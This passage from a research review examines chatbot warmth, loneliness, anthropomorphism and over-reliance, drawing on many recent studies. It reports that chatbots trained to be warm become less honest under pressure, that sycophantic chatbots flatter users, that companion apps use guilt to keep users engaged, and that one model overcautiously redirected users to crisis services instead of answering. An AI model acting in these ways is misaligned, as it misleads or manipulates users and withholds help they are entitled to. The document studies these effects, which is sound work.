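In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argue that the damage came mainly from the conversations used for training. Training on long, varied chats can make a model worse at short factual questions, whatever the tone of the replies. To test this, they built a larger set of 15,870 conversations from the same public collection and trained each of three small models on it twice, once with the original replies and once with warm versions.

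The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the models lost on three tests that both teams used. The figures are averages across three models for Shi and colleagues and five for Ibrahim and colleagues.

| Test | Original replies, Shi and colleagues | Warm replies, Shi and colleagues | Warm replies, Ibrahim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common falsehoods | 7.0 | 5.7 | 8.4 |
| Trivia | 7.0 | 6.7 | 4.9 |
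| Medical exam questions | 5.0 | 5.3 | 8.6 |

On average, the models lost about as much accuracy with the original replies as with the warm ones. Based on these figures alone, warmth itself does not seem to have made the models less accurate.

However, Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of their models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, direct style. Those models did about as well as the originals, or better. If the conversations themselves were the problem, cold training should have done similar damage. Shi and colleagues were answering an earlier version of the work, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, which already reported cold training for two models. A possible reply is that short, direct answers resemble those the tests reward, so a cold style might have offset damage from the conversations.

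Some of Shi and colleagues' results also suggest that warmth can do harm. When they instructed GPT-4o-mini to be warm, without any training, its trivia score fell from 73 to 62 per cent, a drop that training data can't explain. They also trained three models on examples closely matched to the tests. Warm versions of these examples did little harm on most tests, but all three models became less honest under pressure, by 9 to 23 points. When the tone varied to suit the subject, two of the models lost 6 and 8 points and the third gained 20.

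The two teams also disagree about emotional messages. Shi and colleagues added sad, angry, happy or desperate sentences to factual questions. Honesty improved in every model they tested, but medical reasoning got worse in most. Before any extra training, one model's medical reasoning score fell from 43 to 29 per cent, partly because excessive caution, rather than agreement, sometimes led it to refer the user to crisis services instead of answering the question.

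One experiment could settle most of this by training the same models, including large ones, on the same conversations with four sets of replies: the originals, neutral rewrites, warm rewrites and cold rewrites. The neutral rewrites are needed because rewriting may improve or damage a reply whatever its tone. The test questions should require written answers, since models have little room to soften a correction in multiple choice, and some should include sadness or a false belief. Warmth would be the cause if only the models trained on warm replies lost accuracy, whereas the training data would be the cause if those trained on neutral rewrites lost just as much.

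The evidence so far suggests only that training or instructing a model to be warm about everything can make it less accurate, and some of the loss that Ibrahim and colleagues measured may have another cause. Neither team claims that a model can't be both warm and accurate. GPT-4o-mini got its best trivia score when Shi and colleagues told it to use warmth for emotional content and directness for facts.

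### Five days of advice

Most of these experiments lasted a few minutes, but people might come to trust a chatbot more as it has more information about them. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes on each of five days. For one group, the chatbot kept no information between sessions. For another, it received summaries of the earlier conversations, and for a third, it received a profile based on a long questionnaire.

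In all three groups, people felt closer to the chatbot with each session and rated it more competent and more useful. Personalisation did not reliably affect any of these changes. People seem to have warmed to the chatbot through repeated use rather than because it remembered them, although the study had no comparison group without a chatbot.

After the last session, participants took a test of over-reliance. They had to list unusual uses for a household object, and some of the chatbot's suggestions were impossible. Participants believed that part of their bonus depended on giving plausible answers. Those with a personalised chatbot did not accept reliably more of the impossible suggestions. Nobody took the test before the first session, so the results can't show whether five days of growing closeness had made all three groups less careful.

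Participants also revealed more about themselves as the days passed, and the increase was steeper when the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Users who tell a chatbot trained to be warm that they are sad may get less accurate answers just as they are starting to feel close to it. This inference combines findings from two separate studies, and nobody has yet tested it in a single study.

By the end of the study, people were more comfortable asking the chatbot for advice than asking a friend, an acquaintance or an expert. Akbulut and colleagues report that comfort with asking humans fell in the group without personalisation and in the group whose chatbot remembered past conversations. It did not fall in the same way in the group whose chatbot used the questionnaire, perhaps because relying on a form made the chatbot seem less like a person and so less like a replacement for one.

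## Whether loneliness or isolation makes people rely more

The woman with the cold lives alone, and it is tempting to think that this had something to do with her mistake. People who are short of company might be more inclined to believe a machine that always has time for them. The argument needs five claims:

1. Lonely people turn to chatbots more than other people do.
2. Lonely people are readier to see a mind in a machine.
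3. Seeing a mind in a machine makes people trust what it tells them.
4. That trust leads them to accept more wrong answers.
5. Isolated people have fewer others around who would notice an error.

Loneliness can change how people treat an answer in this way only if the middle three claims all hold. The effects described in the other two could cause harm even if trust doesn't change, because someone who asks more questions takes in more errors, and someone with nobody around is less likely to have those errors corrected.

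### Who turns to chatbots

Students who use companion chatbots, which companies sell as friends or partners, are often lonely. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a study in which 90 per cent of these students were lonely, a much higher share than among comparable students. They had chosen a product meant for company, so the figure is weak evidence about people who ask chatbots practical questions, such as bus times. It also can't show whether the loneliness or the chatbot use came first, which Folk and Dunn studied over 12 months.

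Loneliness may not be linked to reliance on general chatbots. *Dual Chain-Mediation of GenAI Chatbots on Loneliness* (2026) reports an online survey of 516 people in China that found almost no correlation (0.04) between loneliness and chatbot use. However, everyone surveyed was already an active user. The answer options for chatbot use also ranged from "never" to "more than one year", so the survey measured how long people had used chatbots, not how much they asked each day.

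People who aren't lonely also have reasons to turn to a chatbot. In *Generative Confidants* (Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine, 2026), 24 people who regularly used AI for emotional support kept diaries for two weeks and then gave interviews. All 24 mentioned convenience, and many valued having something to talk to when no person was available. One wrote that "it's there whenever I'm in trouble". People with plenty of friends could also value this availability in the middle of the night.

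### Loneliness and seeing a mind in machines

Epley, Akalis and colleagues (2008) proposed in *Creating social connection through inferential reproduction* that people who lack human company make up for it by finding human qualities elsewhere, and they reported three studies in support. In the first, people who were lonelier in general attributed more human traits to gadgets. In the other two, the researchers made some participants feel lonely. They also found in the last study that other unpleasant feelings did not simply have the same effect.

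This work is often cited as evidence about technology, but only the first study concerned machines. The two experiments that induced loneliness dealt with supernatural beings and pets. The gadget study was also tiny, with 20 participants according to a reviewer's comments published with Chambers (2022), *Are loneliness and free will beliefs associated with anthropomorphism?*

Bartz, Tchalova and Fenerci (2016), in *Reminders of Social Connection Can Attenuate Anthropomorphism*, repeated the gadget study with 178 people and found the link again. Their gadgets included an alarm clock that rolls off the bedside table when it rings. Before rating the gadgets, some participants listed six traits of a person they trusted, imagined being with that person and wrote a few sentences about it. Others did the same for an acquaintance. Those who had thought about someone they trusted attributed fewer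 human traits to the gadgets than those who had thought about an acquaintance.

The same experiment suggested that loneliness might not be the main cause. The Association for Psychological Science's *Thinking of Loved Ones Lessens Our Need to "Reconnect" Through Anthropomorphism* reports that attachment anxiety, a preoccupation with closeness and signs of rejection, predicted the ratings better than loneliness did.

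Xiao, Elsherif and colleagues (2024) later ran a much larger test, reported in *Insufficient evidence of a positive association between chronic loneliness and anthropomorphism*. They asked 885 Americans about gadgets, pets and supernatural beings. The study was a registered report, meaning that reviewers approved the plan before anyone collected data. This stops researchers from choosing whichever analysis gives the most exciting answer. They found "weak-to-no" support for a positive link between loneliness and anthropomorphism. In *Weak-to-no evidence for a positive link between loneliness and anthropomorphism*, Chambers (2024), the editor who handled the review, calls the result broadly a non-replication.

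Xiao and colleagues used the gadgets from 2008, including a rolling alarm clock, and critics can object that these were out of date and may no longer impress people. Their reviewer, John Protzko, called this objection a trap, because critics can blame a null result on old materials, or say the study was not a real replication if the materials were updated. In a reply published by Peer Community in Registered Reports, the researchers accept that the old gadgets might have contributed to the failure to replicate, but ask people not to dismiss single replications on those grounds once the results are known.

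The ratings may be a more serious problem. Many participants gave the lowest possible scores, which left little variation to link to loneliness, and the different measures of anthropomorphism were only weakly related to each other. By contrast, only 13 per cent of Bartz and colleagues' sample saw no human characteristics in the gadgets, as Tchalova told Vice in *Lonely people are more likely to see objects as humanlike*. The failed replication is therefore weaker evidence about chatbots than its size suggests. But if the ratings don't all measure the same thing, the earlier positive results are doubtful too.

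*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or playing word games. Of the 155 who finished, 78 had the chatbot. Participants filled in a 20-item loneliness questionnaire before they knew which task they would get, and later rated how much they thought the chatbot had feelings, intentions and consciousness.

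The table compares the four studies of machines. The last column gives the smallest correlation that would normally be statistically significant in a study of that size.

| Study | People | What they rated | Link with loneliness | Smallest significant correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epley and colleagues | 20 | Gadgets | Found | 0.44 |
| Bartz and colleagues | 178 | Gadgets | Found | 0.15 |
| Xiao and colleagues | 885 | Gadgets, among other things | Weak to none | 0.07 |
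| Guingrich and Graziano | 78 | Companion chatbot | None | 0.22 |

In a study of 20 people, a link is statistically significant only if it is large, so small studies that find a link tend to exaggerate it. With 885 people, a true correlation of just 0.1 would be detected about 85 per cent of the time.

In the chatbot trial, the correlation between loneliness and how much of a mind people saw in the chatbot was 0.03. With 78 people, the true figure could plausibly lie between about −0.2 and 0.25, so a modest link remains possible. People who said on the first day that they wanted someone to talk to, support or company "right now" did see more of a mind in the chatbot over the next three weeks, with a correlation of 0.40. This was probably not just a habit of giving high ratings, because the same wish did not predict how much of a mind people saw in the word games.

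Wanting company is different from being lonely, though the two are easy to confuse. Guingrich and Graziano point out that people who have been lonely for a long time may lose the will to approach others, because it feels risky or they doubt their social skills. The result for attachment anxiety also fits this distinction. People who are looking for closeness seem more likely to attribute a mind to a machine than people who merely lack closeness.

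Other findings are mixed. *Social Robots As Companions for Lonely Hearts* (2023) lists several studies in which lonelier people saw more human qualities in animals, gadgets or robotic heads. But in three studies in China, Dang and Liu found that people who felt more connected to others saw robots as more human, as Hedrih (2023) reports in PsyPost's *Social connectedness amplifies the tendency to attribute human traits to robots*. The participants only imagined robots from pictures, descriptions or a short video.

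The review *Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety* reports that, among older people living alone with an Alexa voice assistant, the lonelier ones were more likely to greet it as they would a person. The analysis in the original study, *Reducing Loneliness Among Aging Adults*, covered only 16 people. A greeting is also weak evidence that someone believes the assistant has a mind, since Nass and Moon showed that people are polite to computers out of habit.

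### From a mind to trust

Waytz, Heafner and Epley, in *The Mind in the Machine*, tested the next claim with 100 people in a driving simulator. Some drove a normal car. Others had a car that could steer and control its own speed, and an experimenter explained its features. A third group had the same car with a name (Iris), a gender and a recorded human voice that explained the features.

After one course, participants rated the car and said how far they trusted it. On the next course, another vehicle pulled out and hit them, and the researchers measured how much their heart rates rose and how startled they looked. On a combined measure, people trusted Iris more than the nameless self-driving car, by about half a standard deviation. The difference came mostly from their calmer reactions to the crash. Their stated trust did not differ significantly between the two cars.

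Staying calm in a crash is an odd measure of trust, because a friendly voice might soothe people without making them think the car drives better. The questions about the car's mind also overlap with questions about its ability, since they covered how smart it was and how well it could anticipate events and plan a route. Someone who thinks a car plans routes well will naturally trust it to drive, whether or not she thinks it has a mind.

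Trusting a car to steer is also different from believing what a chatbot says about paracetamol. Volpato and colleagues describe the evidence on anthropomorphism and trust in generative AI as mixed. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments on agreement, a human-like style made no significant difference to how far advice swayed people. However, *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) cites a study in which people trusted an extroverted chatbot more as a financial adviser even though its guidance was worse. An outgoing manner can apparently earn undeserved trust, but it is different from seeming to have a mind.

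### From trust to wrong answers

No study appears to have measured or induced loneliness and then tested whether people accept wrong answers from an AI system. This is the most important gap in the argument. One reason may be that separate groups of researchers study reliance and companionship. Cheng and colleagues, in their work on oracle use, describe research on reliance as mostly about tasks with a verifiable answer, while research on companions deals with mood, loneliness and attachment.

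The experiment by Yazan and colleagues comes close to testing this. They gave 199 people six hard factual questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity after Brazil. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, and three of the six answers were wrong. Half the participants saw neutral answers, and the rest saw the same answers with emojis, emotional words and the opening "Amazing question!" Everyone had a web search button and could use any other source.

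People agreed with wrong answers more often when they came from the warm chatbot than from the neutral one. Having a search engine one click away did not prevent over-reliance. Some participants checked every answer and others checked none, which depended more on their existing attitudes than on the answers. The researchers removed people who had agreed with all six answers and finished in under five minutes. This is a sensible way to exclude people who weren't trying, but it may also have excluded some of the most reliant users.

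Yazan and colleagues did not measure loneliness, so their experiment can't show whether lonely people are more susceptible to warmth. The Chinese survey did, and found that lonelier users trusted chatbots' information slightly less, contrary to the argument that loneliness increases trust. The correlation was −0.19, so loneliness accounts for less than 4 per cent of the variation in trust.

The survey's conclusion is that chatbot use contributes to loneliness, partly through trust and "negative emotions", but answers collected at a single time are weak evidence of cause. The questions about negative emotions asked about worries over AI, such as whether frequent use would weaken a person's ability to think, rather than about sadness. Trust is also a poor guide to reliance, so even a clear link between loneliness and distrust wouldn't show that lonely people reject wrong answers more often.

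Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Teenagers' Trust in AI Chatbots*, surveyed 153 Chinese middle-school students and found that the more resilient ones, who cope better with adversity, trusted chatbots more. Greater trust therefore does not always go with greater fragility. These students mostly used chatbots for schoolwork, and the researchers saw little of the strong emotional trust that news reports describe.

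Studies of people who use companion chatbots give clearer evidence that users become attached than that they trust bad advice. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) describes users who came to trust a companion's judgement after it had supported them several times. One kept going back for guidance about a girl he liked, but this is over-reliance only if the guidance was bad.

*When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* reports that, among 666 companion users in China, those who saw the chatbot as more human-like were more emotionally dependent on it. The link was stronger among lonelier people, except on platforms dedicated to companions or characters. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang and colleagues, 2025) also links emotional dependence to trust, but someone can be emotionally dependent on a chatbot and still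 check every fact it gives.

Even if every link in the chain is real, the combined effect could be very small. Suppose that loneliness has a correlation of 0.2 with seeing a mind, seeing a mind has one of 0.3 with trust, and trust has one of 0.4 with accepting wrong answers. If loneliness affects acceptance only through these steps, the overall correlation is

0.2 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.024

A study would need about 13,600 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect. Loneliness might also affect reliance in other ways, such as through low mood or tiredness, which is a reason to test the link between loneliness and reliance directly.

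Such a test would measure loneliness and isolation separately and use the two-step method with a mixture of right and wrong answers. Half the participants could first think about someone close to them, as in the experiment by Bartz and colleagues, which would be kinder than telling people that they face a lonely future. Some should read the same answers on an ordinary web page, to show whether loneliness affects reliance on chatbots in particular. The researchers would also have to count how many right answers people accept, because lonely people may end up no worse off if they accept more right answers as well as more wrong ones.

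### Loneliness and fraud among older people

Research on fraud offers a comparison, because fraud victims also act on false claims from a friendly source. *The Effects of Risky Behaviors and Social Factors* cites earlier studies that linked loneliness to financial exploitation and found that lonely people were more likely to engage with fraudulent offers. *The psychology of the internet fraud victimization of older adults*, a systematic review, lists social loneliness among the traits that researchers have linked to susceptibility. But *Age Modifies the Interactive Effect of Loneliness and Social Support* reports that the relationship varies with both age and social support.

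Some of this research measures whether people believe scams rather than whether they lose money to them. In *Financial Exploitation Vulnerability and Social Isolation in Older Adults*, Gimm and Beach (2020) had 528 people aged 60 or over read six scam scenarios, including a sweepstake and a health product, and rate how credible each was. That resembles judging a chatbot's wrong answer. But *Fraud Prevalence and Prospective Prediction of Fraud Victimization* describes such scales as surrogates for fraud risk, and a person who finds a scam credible may not lose money to it.

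Fraud is only partly comparable to reliance on chatbots. A fraudster looks for lonely people and makes them feel special to get something from them. Questioning the fraudster's story may end the friendship, which gives a lonely person a reason not to ask. When a chatbot gives the wrong tenancy deadline, the error is not part of a scheme to exploit the user, who can challenge the chatbot without losing its company. Fraud can also make people lonelier, through shame or family quarrels, so a correlation between loneliness and fraud doesn't show which came first.

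Companion apps may be closer to the fraud case. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes an audit of six major apps, five of which used tactics such as guilt when users tried to say goodbye. Those tactics kept people talking longer, but that does not show that they also made people believe more of what the companion told them.

### Nobody to ask

Isolation could increase the harm from wrong answers even if loneliness doesn't affect trust. Under the checking rule, p × d × L > c, checking an answer may no longer be worthwhile if it takes more effort (c) or catches fewer errors (d).

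In the example of the man going to the recycling centre, the chatbot has a 10% chance of being wrong, and a wrong answer would waste 100 minutes on a trip. If he has a neighbour who often goes there, he can ask her in three minutes and catch an error half the time. Without her, he might ring the council and spend eight minutes on hold, or check an old leaflet, which takes three minutes but catches only one error in five.

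| Check available | Cost, c | Chance of catching an error, d | Expected saving | Worth checking? | Error rate above which checking pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour | 3 minutes | 0.5 | 5 minutes | Yes | 6% |
| Telephone queue | 8 minutes | 0.5 | 5 minutes | No | 16% |
| Old leaflet | 3 minutes | 0.2 | 2 minutes | No | 15% |
| Slow and poor source | 8 minutes | 0.2 | 2 minutes | No | 40% |

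With the neighbour's help, he makes five wasted trips for every 100 answers. Without her, his options are worse, so he stops checking and makes ten. This can happen even if he doesn't feel lonely, see a mind in the chatbot or trust it more than its record warrants. He isn't showing automation bias either, because he has no contrary evidence to ignore.

The same arithmetic suggests that isolation matters less when the stakes are high. The woman with the cold could have read the box without anyone's help. Even if she had thrown it away, an eight-minute call to a pharmacist would have saved her 22.5 minutes on average, assuming the call was as good a check as reading the box. Isolation is a better explanation for a wasted trip than for an unchecked medicine, unless no pharmacist is available.

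Other people also catch mistakes without being asked. A daughter who sees two boxes of cold remedy beside the paracetamol may warn against taking them together. Criminologists similarly expect fraud to be more common where there are no "capable guardians", such as friends or relatives who help with money.

How often other people catch a chatbot's errors depends on whether users mention its advice to them. For *Financial Scams Targeting Older Adults During COVID-19*, Beach, Czaja and colleagues (2022) interviewed 380 older people by telephone. About 70 had encountered a scam related to the pandemic, and 40 per cent of those told someone about it. If people mentioned a chatbot's advice equally often, and the listener spotted half of the errors, other people would catch one error in five at no cost. That benefit is useful but modest, and, as with Skitka's crews, a second person may catch nothing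 when both are looking at the same prompt.

Some direct evidence indicates that people rely on AI because nobody else is available. Students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) were openly sceptical of AI, and one called it "terrible at math". They used it anyway, because it was available at two in the morning and they could ask without embarrassment. Such students would learn nothing new from a warning that AI makes mistakes. But neither this study nor the diary study by Volpato and colleagues compared isolated people with well-connected ones, so the size of the effect is unknown.

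### The only second opinion

An isolated person may be more exposed to a chatbot's mistakes but also have more to gain from using it, because the alternative is to decide alone. Suppose a man with no one to ask would get 60 of 100 questions right by himself, and the chatbot gets 90 right. If he always follows it, he gets 30 more right and is left with ten errors. A woman with helpful friends might get 80 right without the chatbot. If she follows it and her friends correct three of its ten errors, she gets 13 more right and is left with seven errors.

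A chatbot can also direct people towards human help. One user in *From Reliance to Overreliance* told her companion chatbot that it had helped keep her alive. The chatbot had encouraged her to see a doctor if her health got worse. Taking it away would not give someone in her position human company or medical care.

A chatbot is of little use as a second opinion if it agrees with whatever the user already thinks. Someone with no one else to ask would do better to ask an open question, without saying which answer they hope for.

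He can also ask a second AI system. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people who consulted another AI source tended to be more accurate, but people who used ordinary web search did not. Those who consulted another AI may simply have been more skilled, and the researchers had chosen questions for which search results were misleading. For the recycling centre, asking a second chatbot takes one minute, which is worthwhile if it catches more than one error in ten. It may catch fewer if both systems rely on the same out-of-date council page.

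## Whether chatbot use leaves people more isolated

An isolated man who asks a second chatbot about the recycling centre, instead of ringing someone, gets an answer but has one fewer conversation that week. Some researchers worry that this can become a loop in which a lonely person turns to a chatbot, gives it time and questions that would have gone to other people, and then relies on it more because fewer people are around. The woman with the cold might once have rung her sister, who might have known what was in the sachet, and they would probably have talked about other things too.

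If isolation does increase reliance, it is probably because checking takes more effort and nobody else is there to notice a mistake. Researchers have studied the earlier parts of the loop more closely, and their results depend a good deal on the methods they used.

### Following people for a year

For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed adults in the UK, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that 979 of the 2,149 participants answered all four surveys. In each survey, 26 to 30 per cent said they had used a chatbot socially in the previous four months. Social use included asking for advice on life decisions as well as chatting for company.

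Folk and Dunn used one question to measure how emotionally isolated people felt, which is closer to loneliness than to social isolation as defined earlier. People who felt more isolated in one survey tended to report more social chatbot use in the next, and people whose use had increased tended to feel more isolated later. Folk and Dunn also used a broader and more stable measure of social connection. On this measure, people who felt less connected also went on to use chatbots more, but using chatbots more did not significantly predict feeling less connected.

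The evidence that loneliness comes before chatbot use is firmer than the evidence for the reverse, which rests on a single question. Neither result proves causation. Folk and Dunn asked about major life events and found that people felt less connected after a breakup but did not use chatbots more. Slower changes, such as an illness or a job going badly, could still make someone lonelier and more inclined to talk to a chatbot. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution.

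Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, where people chat with simulated fictional characters, romantic partners and friends, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. How intensively people used chatbots at the start did not directly predict their well-being a year later. But those who used them intensively at the follow-up spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others reported lower well-being.

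Zhang and colleagues interpret this as chatbots replacing time with people. But they measured chatbot use and time with others in the same follow-up survey, so some users may have turned to the chatbot because they were already seeing less of their friends. Nearly two thirds of the original participants had also dropped out.

Crédoc, a French research centre, found that 23 per cent of people under 40 used AI as psychological support, a friend or a romantic partner. People who used AI in these ways had more active social lives than average, but still felt lonely. They may be looking for something their friends don't provide, but those friends could still notice a chatbot's mistakes.

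### Asking people to talk to a chatbot

Experiments can test cause more directly by randomly assigning what participants do. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang and colleagues asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked.

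None of these assignments had a significant effect on loneliness, time with people, emotional dependence or problematic use. An earlier version of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reported small advantages for the voice chatbots, but the revised abstract no longer reports them.

People who chose to talk for longer did worse on all four outcomes, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. This doesn't show that talking for longer caused the worse outcomes, because a bad month could make a person both lonelier and more talkative. Few people talked for long. The average was 5.3 minutes a day, barely above the minimum, and the heaviest user averaged 28.

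Fang and colleagues found that participants who trusted the chatbot more were also more emotionally dependent on it, after adjusting for their earlier dependence (regression coefficient β = 0.13). The researchers measured trust only at the end, so dependence may have led to trust rather than the reverse.

The experiment also had no group without a chatbot. Loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks and so did time spent with other people, but Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

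Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, included the missing comparison by asking half of a large sample of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the other half carried on as usual. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, puts the sample at 12,365 people.

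The group asked to talk to AI became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed than the other group. They also ate more dinners alone and spent less time with friends and family, even though they found their AI conversations pleasant. Fréget told Osmonbekov that such conversations might sometimes "reinforce grievances or prolong rumination", making a person less inclined to go out or call someone.

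This is strong evidence that prompting ordinary adults to confide in AI every day doesn't make them less lonely, though the effects may be small. The trial's registration, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026), describes a planned sample large enough to detect a difference of 0.06 standard deviations, which is too small to notice in a friend.

It is also unclear how much of the harm came from the AI. The comparison group had no daily task, and writing about their troubles in a notebook every evening for a month might also make people feel worse.

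Li and colleagues (2026) assigned 296 first-year university students to one of three daily activities for two weeks, according to UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*. Some texted another first-year student chosen at random, some chatted with "Sam", a chatbot designed to be an ideal supportive friend, and some wrote a one-sentence journal entry.

The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) reports that loneliness fell by about 9 per cent among students who texted a peer and by about 2 per cent in each of the other groups. The chatbot, Sam, expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students were more likely to return empathy to a person. Li suggests that people feel less lonely partly because they can give support as well as receive it.

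According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, the human partners had another advantage because they had met briefly face to face before the texting began, and it is unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier sessions. A fellow student could also become a friend to have lunch with.

Sam did not make students lonelier than the journal did, but this does not necessarily contradict the French result, because the Sam trial could easily have missed an effect as small as those the French trial was designed to find. With about 100 students in each group, a simple comparison would reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. Adjusting for each student's starting score would make smaller differences detectable.

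### Taking chatbots away

These trials asked people to have conversations that many might not have chosen. Most people use general chatbots for errands and work, and some have done so for years. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied those habits by paying regular users of chatbots to stop using them.

The researchers recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84.4 per cent of them, and relationships and personal reflection made up only 3.2 per cent of the topics in their conversations. The researchers randomly assigned 306 people to give up AI assistants for 14 days, for a bonus of $80, and 319 to give them up for one day, for $5.71. They included the one-day break to make the purpose of the study harder to guess. A browser extension blocked 36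 AI sites and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

The table shows how much more the long-break group changed than the one-day group, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness during the two weeks | −0.10 | Yes |
| Loneliness two weeks after the break | −0.16 | Yes |
| In-person interactions, from the main surveys | +0.18 | Yes |
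| Feeling of social support | +0.10 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 | No |
| Social interactions, from daily reports | +0.15 | Yes |
| Time spent socialising, from daily reports | +0.13 | No |
| Time spent working, from daily reports | −0.05 | No |

The paper's abstract states that the break significantly increased the time people spent socialising. Averaged over the two weeks, the increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.077), but the gap between the groups grew significantly over that period. The evidence that people had more interactions is stronger than the evidence that they spent more time socialising.

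The effect on loneliness is small. If the groups started out alike, a random person from the long-break group would be less lonely than a random person from the one-day group about 53 times in 100, compared with 50 if the break had no effect. The reported p-value of 0.028 implies a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.19 to −0.01, so the true effect could be nearly twice the estimate or close to zero.

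Participants knew whether they were giving up AI for a day or two weeks, and people who go without a useful tool for two weeks may want to feel that it did them good. But the break did not significantly improve their reported mood or general well-being, as it probably would have if they had simply been giving more positive answers.

Dropout is a more difficult problem. At the end of the two weeks, 85.9 per cent of the long-break group completed the survey, compared with 74.3 per cent of the one-day group, who had much less money at stake. If the people who left the one-day group were less lonely than those who stayed, the break would look more effective than it was. Zhao and colleagues got similar estimates in a separate analysis that adjusted for dropout.

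The long-break group's replies give some signs of how the break worked. At the end, the researchers asked the group how their social interactions had changed. About 42 per cent of the replies described an improvement, and about as many described little or no change. In 7.7 per cent, people said they had turned to others for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI, for example by asking relatives for recipes. Others mentioned having more free time or seeking out longer conversations. The question didn't ask directly about turning to others, so 7.7 per cent may be an underestimate.

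The effect of stopping on loneliness did not depend on how much time people had spent on AI each day, but those who had had a ChatGPT account for longer benefited more. This suggests that chatbots do not simply take up time that would have gone to other people, because then the heaviest users should have benefited most. Perhaps people who had had an account for longer had got out of the habit of asking others, however long they used the chatbot each day.

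A change of habit could also explain why the effect lasted. Two weeks after the break, the long-break group said they were using AI less than the other group, but usage records from the 326 people who shared them showed no significant difference. The long-break group may have gone back to ChatGPT while keeping up some of the contact with other people.

### When other people seem like harder work

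A chatbot might also change how people feel about human company without reducing the time they spend in it. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 Americans that tested whether a flattering chatbot has this effect.

In one study, 592 people discussed a personal situation with either a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot, then imagined discussing it with someone they would normally confide in. Those who had used the sycophantic chatbot expected to need more effort to make this person understand them (a difference of 0.18 standard deviations) and were more likely to feel that they had already talked about the situation enough (0.26 standard deviations).

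A longer study assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Chatbot users had 12 conversations over three weeks. The sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. By the end, people in the sycophantic group were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to close friends and family. They did not spend less time with other people.

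The result about effort comes from a single conversation and concerns what people expected, not what happened when they talked to their friend. It therefore doesn't show that human contact came to feel more effortful over time, as the title suggests. The three-week result about satisfaction compares two chatbots, so it shows that flattery makes a difference, not that using a chatbot is worse than using none. Both effects are small, and Ibrahim and colleagues found that they were no stronger in people with weaker social ties.

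Still, a chatbot's flattery may keep users from getting advice that could correct it. Suppose a man tells a chatbot about a quarrel with his brother and it agrees with everything he says. If he then feels he has talked about it enough, he may never learn that a friend thinks he was wrong, even if he sees that friend as often as before.

### Relief, and people with nobody to lose

Other experiments found that chatbots help, at least for a while. De Freitas and colleagues (2026), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, report that talking to a companion chatbot relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a person, and gave momentary relief over the course of a week. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes a study in which an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube, keeping a journal or talking to a task-based assistant. It also mentions a six-week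 study in which students assigned a wellness companion had better emotional well-being than students not assigned one.

Some longer projects also had encouraging results. ICT&Health's *AI companions may deepen loneliness among vulnerable users* mentions South Korean students whose loneliness fell by an average of 15 per cent over four weeks of using a social chatbot several times a week. Osmonbekov mentions a New York pilot programme in which nearly 1,000 older adults used a chatbot and reported less loneliness. These declines are hard to interpret on their own, because loneliness also fell a little among Li's students who wrote one sentence a day.

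Short-term relief is consistent with the less favourable trials. Li's students were in a less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after writing in the journal, but two weeks later they were no less lonely than the journal writers. A conversation with a chatbot can improve someone's evening without giving them more human company afterwards. Whether that is a problem depends on how they would otherwise have spent the evening.

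Few of these studies focused on very lonely people. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, loneliness at the start averaged 2.22 on a scale from 1 to 4. Li and colleagues chose new university students because the move puts them at risk of loneliness, but students are surrounded by people they could get to know. Elizabeth Dunn, that study's senior author, said that AI companions might be valuable for more isolated people, such as older adults.

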